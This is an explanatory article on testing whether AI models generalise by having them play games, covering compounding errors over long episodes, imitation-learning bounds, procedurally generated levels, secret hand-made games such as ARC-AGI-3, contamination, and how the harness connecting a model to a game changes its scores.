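# Testing whether AI models generalise by having them play games

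## What a game tests that a set of questions does not

Most tests of AI models are static benchmarks: fixed sets of questions that a model answers once each, where no answer affects a later question. As *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) points out, this format uses the same input and one reference answer for every model, which makes comparison easy. In a game, a player makes a long series of decisions, and each one changes the situation it faces next. Researchers use games to study whether a model can explore, remember, plan and recover from its mistakes, and above all whether it generalises, meaning that its ability carries over to new situations.

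Chess can be used for both kinds of test. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) gave language models 559 puzzles. In each one, the model sees a position with its legal moves and has to find the best move; longer puzzles repeat this for up to five positions, and the model has to get all of them right. Four of the models then played Stockfish, a chess engine, three times from each of ten starting positions, for at most ten moves a game. Stockfish also measured how much worse each move was than the best one available, in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). DeepSeek V4 Pro's median loss per move was 47 centipawns, or about half a pawn, and its mean loss was 4,608. Anyone who sampled its moves one at a time would mostly have seen passable ones, but a few were catastrophic, and Stockfish checkmated it in 9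 of 30 games.

Getting better at the puzzles did not clearly improve play, either. An automatic search for better prompts raised the puzzle score of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite from 26% to 34%, but its mean loss per move in play fell only from 56 to 53 centipawns, well within the noise. This is partly due to the choice of positions, since a puzzle always contains a tactic and a quiet opening position often doesn't. Ten moves are also only the start of a game. *LLM CHESS* (2025) found that many models of that year could not consistently beat a randomly moving opponent in full games.

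### The game loop

A game environment is a program that repeatedly shows a player an observation and accepts an action until play ends. An episode is one play of a game from its start to a win, a loss or a cut-off. The player's policy is the learned or written rule for choosing an action from what the player has seen. Since a language model produces text and most games expect something else, the evaluator also needs a harness, which is software that passes observations to the model, keeps its memory, offers it tools and turns its output into game actions.

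*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) describes a harness of this kind for six games. The first prompt gives the rules and lists the available actions. At every turn the harness shows the model its recent history, up to 16 observations, and the model replies with an action in words. If the reply isn't a valid action, the harness reports this to the model and plays a default, such as doing nothing, so the episode can continue. Some design choices like these change the result a great deal.

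Theorists write the loop as a partially observed decision process. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, set out the simpler version in which the player sees the full state. Most games need one more layer, which hides part of it. At step $h$:

- The game is in a hidden state $s_h$, which includes things the player cannot see, such as unexplored rooms or an opponent's cards.
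- The player receives an observation $o_h$, which depends on $s_h$.
- Its policy $\pi$ picks an action $a_h$ from the history so far, $(o_1, a_1, \dots, o_h)$.
- The environment pays a reward $r_h$ and moves to a new state $s_{h+1}$ with probability $P(s_{h+1} \mid s_h, a_h)$. This transition rule covers dice and opponents' replies as well as the mechanics of the game.
- The loop repeats until the game ends or $h$ reaches the horizon $H$, the maximum number of steps.

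The value of a policy is the total reward it can expect over an episode:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h\Big]$$

A player needs the whole history of the game because the latest observation may not be enough. For example, if it saw a key three rooms ago, it has to remember that. Players also need a world model, an internal account of how the game works that lets them predict what an action will do. In some tests, such as the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), they must also work out the goal for themselves.

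A static benchmark fits the same notation with $H = 1$. Its author decides which questions appear and how often, and the model's answers do not change that. When $H$ is larger than 1, the mix of states a player meets depends on its own policy. Two models playing the same game are therefore tested on different positions, and the weaker one spends its time in lost positions that the stronger one never reaches. The same caveat applies to the centipawn losses above, because each model incurred them in positions it had helped create.

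### Small errors over many steps

Suppose a player chooses correctly at 99% of steps, any single error loses the game, and errors are independent. Its chance of getting through 100 steps is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to show that, with step accuracy $p$, the chance of success falls to $s$ after roughly $\ln s / \ln p$ steps. A player with 99% accuracy has a 50% chance of getting through 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy has the same chance of getting through 693. A static benchmark would score these two players less than one percentage point apart. *LUMINA* (2026) reports that models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family got more than 60% of steps right in simple simulated worlds, even at lengths where they almost never finished the task.

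Results on short chess puzzles fit the formula quite closely. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained a small language model, KinGPT, only on chess positions paired with their best moves. He tested it on 300 checkmate puzzles, 100 each needing one, two and three moves. It found 84.6% of the moves and solved 74.5% of the puzzles, compared with the roughly 72% it would have solved if its errors were independent.

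Over longer stretches the formula can mislead badly, partly because players can recover from mistakes. A chess move that gives up half a pawn's worth of advantage need not lose the game, and Sinha and colleagues state that their derivation rules out self-correction. Errors can also cluster. Suppose a player errs at every step in one 100-step game out of a hundred and never errs in the others. Its step accuracy is 99%, and it wins 99% of its games, while the formula gives 37%.

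Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, tested a case where recovery is close to impossible. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, compute a cryptographic hash through 196 consecutive tool calls, carrying four 32-bit numbers from each call to the next. One wrong digit ruins the result. At 99% accuracy per call, the formula predicts about 14% success. On the provider where the method worked, 34 runs produced an answer, and 21 of those (62%) were correct. Another 71 runs there produced no answer, because the model looped or stopped early or because the researchers abandoned the run during development. Counting those as failures lowers the rate to 20%. The two rates correspond to about 99.8% and 99.2% accuracy per call, so the model was very reliable at each step on either count, provided that the harness kept its earlier reasoning in context. Seven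 long runs skipped exactly the same eight rounds of the procedure, which would be unlikely if errors were independent.

### When a mistake changes the next question

One cause of clustering is that a mistake can take the player somewhere unfamiliar. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed this for policies that learn by copying an expert. Suppose the copy picks a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in the states that the expert visits. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let $C(\pi)$ be the expected total cost over $H$ steps. With $\pi^*$ as the expert's policy, their result, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it, is:

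$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + H^2 \epsilon$$

$H$ is squared because one mistake can lead to many more. At each of the $H$ steps, the copy has a chance of about $\epsilon$ of making its first mistake. That mistake may lead to a state that the expert never visited and the training data don't cover, and the copy may then keep making mistakes for up to $H$ more steps. Multiplying the number of steps, the chance of a first mistake at each step, and the number of mistakes that can follow gives $H \times \epsilon \times H$.

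With 100 steps and a 1% error rate, the bound allows an extra cost of 100, which means failure at every step. If mistakes had no effect on later states, the same copy would average one mistake per episode. The bound describes the worst case, and Ross and colleagues note that the cost grows this fast in some problems.

The harm mistakes do depends on how easily they can be undone. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action adds to the final cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that a policy with error rate $\epsilon$ in the states it reaches *itself* has an extra cost of at most $uH\epsilon$. For small $u$, this bound grows in proportion to the horizon $H$ rather than its square. To get such a policy, their method, DAgger, lets the learner play, has the expert label each state the learner reached with the right action, adds these examples to the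 training data and trains the learner again. DAgger did better than earlier approaches on the racing game Super Tux Kart and on Super Mario Bros.

Foster and colleagues show, though, that for a given number of demonstrations, the performance gap between a plain copier and the expert can grow linearly with the horizon rather than quadratically. Their proof assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same state, that the learner uses one rule for all steps and can represent the expert's rule, and that training uses the logarithmic loss, the usual choice for language models. If the expert sometimes acts at random, the growth can again be quadratic.

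### Long runs in language models

A language model's own output becomes part of its next input, so it can have the same problem outside a game. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. Each turn, the model is given one word and has to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models they tried got the first step right, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half its runs.

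Accuracy on individual turns also fell, which a constant error rate cannot explain. To find the cause, the researchers edited the record of the model's earlier answers, inserted errors at a chosen rate, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an addition as correct if it was right for the total it started from, even if that total was wrong. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the model made. Very large models did well with a long record free of errors but still got worse when the record contained mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suspect that a model trained to continue text in a likely way will follow a record full of errors with another error.

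Self-conditioning lowers the win rate in games that allow a comeback, because the player has to recover from a bad position when its earlier errors make further errors more likely. If the first error always ended the game, self-conditioning would not affect the win rate.

Models that write out their reasoning before they answer largely avoid the effect. With this "thinking" mode switched on, Qwen3 models did not lose accuracy even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Thinking also let models carry out longer tasks in a single turn. OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps at 80% accuracy or better, compared with 432 for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, both from 2025.

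Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, found a related weakness in Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off. The model kept a ledger for 400 steps and numbered each entry. Without interference, it made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one number in the model's record by ten, and in all 20 runs the model carried on counting from the wrong number. This differs from self-conditioning, since the model kept adding one correctly but did not correct the wrong starting point. When Serval put a reminder of the true count before each later message, the model corrected itself within two steps in all 20 runs. In many games the next observation provides such a reminder by showing the actual state, though not in games that hide much of it.

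Newer models still do worse on long tasks than on short ones. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for working 3D worlds in which one event sets off the next. On one of its tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 (run in the Claude Code harness) scored about a fifth as much on 13-step chains as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra held up best when it ran in OpenAI's coding harness. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such results, is named for this shortfall, in which a model may handle any one step well but the system around it still cannot be trusted to complete a long task.

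A model can also fail to act on something it knows, and this kind of failure has little to do with length. When Paglieri and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, about eating rotten food in the dungeon game NetHack, it correctly said that this was very dangerous, but it often died from doing so when it played. A game tests whether the model notices that a fact is relevant without a question pointing to it.

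### What counts as generalisation

Even good play over a whole game does not necessarily show that a model generalises. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) distinguishes skill at a task from the ability to acquire new skills, and argues that a developer can give a system any level of skill through built-in knowledge or training data. He imagines a lookup table that finds the stored situation most similar to the current one and plays the action recorded with it. With enough recorded situations, it could master any video game for which the developer can generate unlimited data, but it would be useless at a game it had no data for.

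His real example is OpenAI Five, which learned the team game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top professionals. It handled only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and when OpenAI let the public play against it, people well below champion level found within days how to beat it reliably. Tang's KinGPT is a smaller example of the same problem. It has 25 million parameters and can do nothing except the checkmate puzzles, but on those it beat ChessGPT, a chess-trained language model more than a hundred times its size.

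Chollet grades generalisation by how much a new situation differs from earlier ones. Local generalisation means handling new examples of a known kind. Broad generalisation means handling a wide category of tasks, including situations the system's creators could not have foreseen. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019, he knew of no example of extreme generalisation outside biology.

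Many game tests measure a narrower kind of generalisation than they seem to. CoinRun, for instance, tests a trained player on levels it has never seen. Researchers can then report a generalisation gap, the difference between performance on the levels or games used in training and performance on unseen ones. But the same generator produces both the training levels and the new ones, so Chollet counts success on the new levels as local generalisation only, however small the gap.

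He also asks whether the situation is new only to the model or also to its developer. A developer who knows the test game can build hints into the harness or train the model on close imitations. The model will then do well at a game it has never seen because a person has already solved part of it. Ensuring that the game is new to both requires a held-out game, which the evaluator keeps from the model and its developers until the test. If the training data contains the test material or close copies of it, which is called contamination, the game is not new even to the model. Lesort and colleagues drew their puzzles from a public database and say that they cannot rule out contamination.

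Interaction and novelty are separate properties of a test. A static benchmark can consist of questions unlike anything in the training data, while chess is interactive but very familiar. A model that loses at chess may struggle with long runs of decisions rather than with novelty. An evaluator has to control both properties to draw any conclusion about generalisation.

### Learning from text and learning from reward

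A language model first learns by predicting the next word or piece of a word in existing text. The text stays the same whatever the model predicts, so this is a form of imitation, and the model may handle unfamiliar states badly. In reinforcement learning, the model acts, the environment responds, and training uses a reward for the outcome to adjust the model's policy. The model then practises in situations that its own actions produced, including those that follow from its mistakes.

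Sinha and colleagues suggest that one reason thinking models resist self-conditioning is that developers can now train models on rewards alone, whereas they could once refine them only on human demonstrations. Another possible reason is that the harness removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn afresh. Their experiment does not separate the two explanations.

Frontier models now get much of this training on tasks with many steps. Programming suits it well because software can check the result automatically. Current models have therefore practised acting, seeing what happens and trying again, though not necessarily in the game being tested. Critics used to explain poor play by saying that language models had trained only on static tasks, but that explanation fits current models less well. The ARC Prize Foundation argues that reasoning models can automate any domain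 where the base model has enough knowledge and an exact check of correctness exists. Games meet the second condition almost by definition, because they keep score. A developer who has a copy of the test game, or who can generate many games like it, can train a model on it directly.

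## How evaluators obtain games a model has not seen

Evaluators can make some or all of a game new to a model. Some only add randomness to a familiar game, some generate new levels for it, and others give the model rules it has not seen before. Some designers invent whole games and keep them secret from both the model and its developer. A high score is better evidence of generalisation when more of the game is new, but new games take more work to make than new levels.

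### Public games and memorised play

The Arcade Learning Environment (2013) lets programs play about 60 games for the Atari 2600 console. It became a standard test for reinforcement learning, and researchers usually trained a player on a game and reported its score on that same game. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) examined a further weakness in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*. The environment was deterministic, meaning that every episode began in the same state and the same actions always led to the same result. A player could therefore score well by repeating a good sequence of actions without looking at the screen.

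An algorithm named the Brute records every history of play it has tried, follows the best one so far, and occasionally takes a random action to look for a better one. In an earlier comparison, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

Machado and colleagues proposed a remedy, sticky actions. At each step, the environment carries out the player's chosen action $a$ only with probability $1-\varsigma$, and otherwise repeats the action it carried out last:

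$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

They set $\varsigma$ to 0.25. If each action differs from the one before, the chance that ten in a row all take effect on time is $0.75^{10}$, or about 6%, so a memorised sequence soon goes wrong. A player that watches the screen can correct for the delay. The researchers compared the Brute with DQN, a neural network that learns from the screen image, on five games:

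| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

On Asterix and Space Invaders, the Brute scored about twice as high as DQN until the researchers added sticky actions, when its score collapsed. Other remedies work less well. Starting each episode from a random position leaves the rest of the game deterministic, so methods like the Brute still do well. Replacing some actions with random ones can penalise good players, as in Q\*bert, where one wrong jump takes the character off the edge of a pyramid. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for this kind of research, switches sticky actions on by default. Sticky actions usually lowered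 the scores of the two algorithms compared in *Dopamine*, but the better algorithm stayed ahead.

A high Atari score with sticky actions shows that a player responds to what it sees, but not that it could handle a different level. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, call sticky actions a superficial remedy because the player still meets nearly identical states in every episode. Machado and colleagues thought wholly new problems would be the ideal test but impractical. They recommended that developers tune their methods on some games and report results on the rest, which keeps the settings general even though the player still trains on each game it is scored on.

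### New levels under the same rules

A level generator solves part of this problem with little effort. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. The generator builds each level from a number, so researchers can produce billions of levels and keep the training and test levels separate.

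If $J_\ell(\pi)$ is the expected score of policy $\pi$ on level $\ell$, the generalisation gap for $n$ training levels from a generator $D$ is:

$$G(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_{\ell_i}(\pi) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\ell \sim D}\big[J_\ell(\pi)\big]$$

Cobbe and colleagues trained players on sets of different sizes, always for 256 million steps, and tested them without further training. With the better of their two standard networks, the players solved these percentages of levels:

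| Training levels | Solved in training set | Solved among new levels | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 2,000 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 6.9 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 |

Ranking the players by training score alone would have put the worst one first. The number of training levels needed to close the gap between training and test scores also depends on the game. In random mazes where the player saw only the cells around it, and so had to remember where it had been, the gap was still almost 12 points with 16,000 training mazes and closed only at about 128,000. Adding randomness during training, such as by sometimes overriding the player's action, improved scores on new CoinRun levels more than any standard method against memorisation that the researchers tried.

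Cobbe and colleagues then built Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels. Their usual test trains a player on 500 levels of a game and scores it on unseen ones. Closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 training levels. In some games the gap was small because the player did badly on the training levels too, so evaluators need to look at the test score as well as the gap.

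One experiment imitated Atari by training AI players on a fixed sequence of levels. Players moved on when they completed a level and started over when they failed. They became competent at the first several levels of most games, but when the researchers put the levels in random order, the results showed that the players had learned almost nothing about the game in general. An AI player can therefore make steady progress through a game with fixed levels, as most commercial games have, without learning skills that carry over to new levels.

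A model that scores well on new Procgen levels has not simply memorised levels, but it may have learned habits that only suit the generator that made them. Justesen, Torrado and colleagues (2018) found in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* that training on generated levels can stop a model overfitting to particular levels but make it overfit to the kind of level the generator makes. In CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the far right, and a later experiment moved it. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a 2020 contest whose organisers made four new games for the final evaluation, so that entrants could not tune their training methods to them.

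### New rules at test time

A player that has mastered every CoinRun level knows only one set of rules. Competitions in general game playing test programs on games whose rules the programmers have not seen. *General Game Playing* (Genesereth, Love and Pell, 2005) describes the first one, which the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) ran with a $10,000 prize. Entrants submit programs that can read a formal description of any game, and the organisers supply the descriptions when play begins. Unlike the chess computer Deep Blue, such a program cannot rely on algorithms designed in advance for a specific game (AAAI, 2010). In IEEE Spectrum's *Building AI to Play by Any Rules*, Genesereth asked whether the intelligence of a game-playing program lies in the program or in the programmer who understood the rules and devised the method.

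The rules in this competition are new but complete. A program can use them to work out the result of any move before making it, so it can search through possible continuations. Winning shows that the program's methods of search and evaluation suit many games, but not that it can discover how a game works.

The General Video Game AI competition, which began in 2014, withholds the rules of its games. *General Video Game AI* (Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues, 2018) explains why, using the example of a simulated car-racing contest whose entries got faster over more than five years but relied more and more on engineering specific to that one game. The new competition's organisers wanted to make such engineering impossible. They write small arcade games in a common description language and group them in sets of ten, with five levels per game. Entrants can practise on public sets, but the test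 set stays on the organisers' server, and every event needs a new test set.

A program in this competition gets the score and the positions and types of the objects on the screen, but not the game's rules. In the planning tracks, it also gets a simulator. It can copy the current state, try an action in the copy and see the result, as long as it replies within 40 milliseconds. This makes learning the rules much less necessary. YOLOBOT, which won four of the eight single-player planning contests up to 2018, chooses which of several specialised sub-programs should play. Genesereth's question applies here too, since people wrote the sub-programs and the rule for choosing between them.

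The learning track removes the simulator, and results there were poor. In 2017, programs had five minutes to practise on three levels of each unseen game before the organisers scored them on two others. The following year, the organisers made the games public and hid only some levels. A sample DQN player scored 61.5 on one hidden level, far above a random player's −0.5, but Perez-Liebana and colleagues attribute this to how closely the level resembles one in the training set. On the game's other two hidden levels, DQN scored −1 and 0.3, about as badly as random play. Hiding a level therefore does not ensure that it differs enough from the training levels to count as new.

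### Games that a language model writes

People have to invent every new set of games for such competitions, which limits the supply. Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, had a language model do the work. Their test, gg-bench, rests on the idea that a model can write games it cannot itself play well. They built it in stages:

- OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, wrote 1,000 rulebooks for two-player games and then a program for each. This cost $1,162.
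- Automatic checks removed games that crashed, ran on too long or needed too much computation.
- For each remaining game, a reinforcement-learning agent trained by playing against itself for a million steps. The researchers saved versions of it along the way and had them play each other.
- They kept a game only if one version beat another more than 80% of the time. The losing version became the opponent for the language models, which guaranteed that the opponent was beatable.

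Only 126 games were left. A language model plays 30 matches of each game, and is given the rules, the current position and the legal moves. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did not reason at length before moving, won about 9% of their matches. Reasoning models won between 31% (OpenAI's o3-mini) and 36% (o1). These models are now old, and the scores mainly show how much reasoning before each move helped with rules the models had just read.

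It is less certain how new the games are. The researchers compared the programs with a plagiarism detector. The median similarity between a game and its closest match was 0.41, compared with 0.72 for sample sets of plagiarised code. This measures whether the games differ from one another, but a game can be unlike the other 125 and still be well known. In Isolation, one of the published examples, players take turns claiming squares on a line, never next to a claimed square, until someone cannot move. Mathematicians have long studied this game as Node Kayles. When the researchers repeated the process with GPT-4o writing the games, only 10 of 1,000 passed the checks, and eight of those were close variants of noughts and crosses.

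The checks also favour number games, which rose from 20% of the original set to 37% of the final one. Combat games fell from 31% to 9%, probably because their winning conditions are harder to program. A high score on gg-bench would show that a model can read a page of unfamiliar rules and play well, at least in short games with simple positions. Verma and colleagues published the games, so later models may have trained on them, but anyone can repeat the process with a stronger model writing new games.

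### Games rebuilt from popular ones

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GameStore*, argue that a test of human-like general intelligence should use games that people design and enjoy, because most possible games would appeal to nobody. They started from the top charts of Apple's App Store in 15 countries and of the PC games shop Steam. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5, then used a language model to select 100 that would fit into a few minutes of play and needed no specialised knowledge.

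Claude Sonnet 4.5 used a description of each game to rewrite it as a small program with keyboard controls, several levels and a score. After automatic tests, one of the researchers played the game and told the model what to fix, about five times on average. Each game took roughly half an hour to make. The same procedure can produce variants with new mechanics. The researchers published 10% of the games and kept the rest private.

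The study compared seven models from 2025 with 106 people, who each played ten games for two minutes per game. The models could not react in real time, so the harness paused the game every second while they chose the next second's actions. The best model scored 8.5% of the human median, taking the geometric mean over the games. On 30% to 40% of the games, the models scored less than 1% of the human median. Slow reactions do not seem to explain the low scores, because the models did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games. They scored lowest on games that required memory, planning or working out how the game behaves.

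The copies closely follow the original games, which makes them realistic but less novel. People who watched clips of a copy and its original rated the similarity of their mechanics at 85.6 out of 100, compared with 16.8 for unrelated games. A model could therefore know about a private game from reading about its original. This makes the low scores more striking, since any such knowledge should have helped. A high score would be harder to interpret, because it would show that a model can pick up ordinary casual games quickly, but not how much it already knew about them.

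### Games newer than the training data

Well-known games come with rulebooks, walkthroughs, forum advice and records of play, and much of this ends up in the training data of language models. Verma and colleagues point out that the web holds millions of chess games, so a model can play well by recalling them. Ying and colleagues give possible contamination as one reason not to test directly on commercial games, since model developers do not disclose their training data. GPT-4o's deaths from rotten food in NetHack showed that written advice does not guarantee good play. But when a model plays a famous game well, outsiders can rarely tell how much of its play is recall.

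An evaluator can use a game released after the model's training data ends, to avoid guides in that data. This also gives access to larger and more polished games than a research group could make. However, the game may still be partly familiar to the model. A sequel such as Slay the Spire 2 shares many rules with its predecessor, and advice written for older games in a genre will help with a new one. Previews and demos may also have appeared before the cut-off date, and a model with a search tool can look up guides during the test.

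A game's novelty is also temporary. A game released in June is new to a model whose training data ends in May, but not to one whose data ends in December. If the later model plays better, the reason may be that its data included guides to the game. Comparisons across generations of models therefore need a steady supply of new releases, and these will vary in difficulty from year to year. AI GameStore plans to keep drawing on new releases, and its short, uniform copies would make the games easier to compare.

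### Hand-made secret games

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, set out to make games that are new to both models and developers. Its first two tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of static puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced an interactive successor. Human designers made its games by hand, and the games give players no instructions, rules or stated goals.

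The ARC Prize Foundation describes a format in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. A game allows some or all of seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on a chosen cell. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reactions don't help. In one public game, ls20, the player moves around a map and has to transform a symbol until it matches a target. No text explains this, so the player has to work out what the keys do, what the objects are for and what counts as winning.

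Each game has several levels. The first is an easy tutorial that shows the basic interaction without words. Later levels combine what the player has learned with new elements, so a player who got through the first level by luck will usually fail later. The designers consider it a mistake for a game to use one mechanic throughout and only get bigger.

The games assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, which people acquire in early childhood. This includes knowing that objects persist and collide, that shapes can be symmetrical or lie inside one another, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. The designers exclude letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also withhold the games' informal names and publish four-character codes instead, since a name could hint at the goal. These restrictions put people and models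 on a more equal footing and leave little use for facts that a model has read. To check that the games are fair, ten people try each one, and at least two must finish it.

The Foundation also requires each game to differ from existing video games and from its own earlier games. For pairs of games, it has a test based on program length. Let $L(A)$ and $L(B)$ be the lengths of programs that solve games $A$ and $B$ separately, and $L(A,B)$ the length of one program that solves both. The games are probably too similar if

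$$L(A,B) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\big(L(A) + L(B)\big)$$

This is a lenient test. A program that solves both games also solves each of them, so it cannot be shorter than the shortest program for either one. If $L(A)$ and $L(B)$ are the shortest possible lengths, the condition holds only when they are equal and a single program of that length solves both games. In practice, programs are somewhat longer than necessary, but the test will still catch mostly near-duplicates, and two games could share several mechanics and pass. Any novelty beyond that depends on the designers' judgement.

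A 2025 preview with three public and three hidden games showed that novelty was not enough to make a game a good test. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that some of the games could be beaten by trying actions more or less at random. The winning entry, StochasticGoose, used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen and tried those first. It completed 18 levels but took 255,964 actions.

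The Foundation responded by requiring that a player acting at random beat a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. To check this, software maps the states that a player can reach from the start of a level, merges identical ones, and calculates or bounds the chance that random actions lead to a win. The designers tolerate lucky wins on tutorial levels, such as the first level of ls20, where the chance is 1 in 355. The limit applies only to purely random play, whereas StochasticGoose had learned which actions were worth trying. To deal with that kind of search, the scoring penalises players that use many more actions than people do.

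The finished games fall into three sets:

| Set | Games | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Shows people and developers what the games are like |
| Semi-private | 55 | Tests commercial models through their providers' interfaces, with a small risk of leaks |
| Fully private | 55 | Scores entries in the ARC Prize competition |

A model that does well on the private games has worked out unfamiliar rules and goals from its own actions. None of the other tests requires this to the same degree. The evidence covers only turn-based puzzles on a small grid, and its strength depends on how likely it is that nobody prepared the model for such puzzles.

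### Training on lookalikes

Keeping games private does not hide their format, and the ARC Prize Foundation describes how a developer could exploit this. A model generates new tasks in the style of the public ones and tries to solve them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Repeating this can produce millions of tasks. If they cover the possible tasks densely enough, every hidden task will be similar to one the model has practised, even if none has leaked.

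Synthetic tasks help on the static puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team that won the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition used them heavily and solved 24% of the private tasks. Entrants in that open contest were free to specialise, but the Foundation is concerned that general-purpose models have had similar preparation that nobody has disclosed.

The ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC puzzles, which models receive as grids of digits. People see the same grids with each digit shown as a fixed colour. The Foundation's prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours, but the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the correct colours for those digits. The model had evidently recognised the puzzles from their format alone, and Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC data are well represented in what it learned.

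The colours show that the model was familiar with ARC, but not how it became familiar. The public puzzles had been online since 2019, so the model could have learned the colour code from ordinary web text, without any deliberate training on puzzles. Chollet and colleagues believe that overfitting to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 is happening, but say they cannot tell whether it is accidental or intentional, or how much it raises scores. The example concerns static puzzles, so it is not evidence about ARC-AGI-3.

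A general objection to such tests is that once evaluators publish a format, developers can train for it, and high scores then stop being evidence of generalisation. The Foundation largely accepts this about its first two tests. For ARC-AGI-3, it deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones. They are harder and share few mechanics with the public games, so training on imitations of the public set should be of limited use. ARC-AGI-3 also has 110 private games and only 25 public ones, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public tasks for every private one. The Foundation leaves scores on the public games off its official leaderboard and aims to report only systems that nobody has specially prepared for the test.

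This makes training for the test harder but does not prevent it. The grid, the actions and the list of core knowledge are public, so a developer could use a strong model to invent thousands of games with varied mechanics that fit them, without imitating the 25 public games. The Foundation cannot inspect a company's training data to check whether it has done this. The Foundation's semi-private games also pass through the provider's servers each time a model is tested, so they become less secret unless the Foundation replaces them.

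Whether such training would invalidate a high score is open to dispute. A model that has practised on a vast range of invented games and then masters hidden ones with different mechanics has generalised to some extent. On Chollet's definition, though, much of that skill may come from the developer's training data, and the score would overstate how well the model learns something really new. Evaluators could separate the two explanations by giving the same models unfamiliar games with other displays and controls, where practice on ARC-style grids should help much less than a general ability to learn.

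## How a model is connected to a game, and how much that changes the result

A language model plays even a game that nobody has seen before through a harness, the software that connects it to the game. Changing the harness can change the score more than changing the model does. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on hidden ARC-AGI-3 games with two harnesses. On the same games, the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other. The harnesses differed mainly in what the model could remember from one move to the next.

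### One turn, step by step

The harness first converts the screen into text or an image. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the model each ARC-AGI-3 board as text, with one character for each of the 64 by 64 cells. This loses no information, but two cells that touch vertically end up about 64 characters apart, so the model has to reconstruct shapes that a person would see at once. An image keeps shapes together, but models often misjudge positions in it. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) draws grid lines and coordinates over the image to address this. It can also replace the image with a list of objects from the game program, such as "Box at (2,3)". This prevents perception errors, but the test then no longer covers perception.

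In ARC-AGI-3, one action can also set off an animation, which arrives as a series of boards. If a harness passed on only the last board, the model would not see how an object got to its new place. Passing on all of them uses up space in the model's context.

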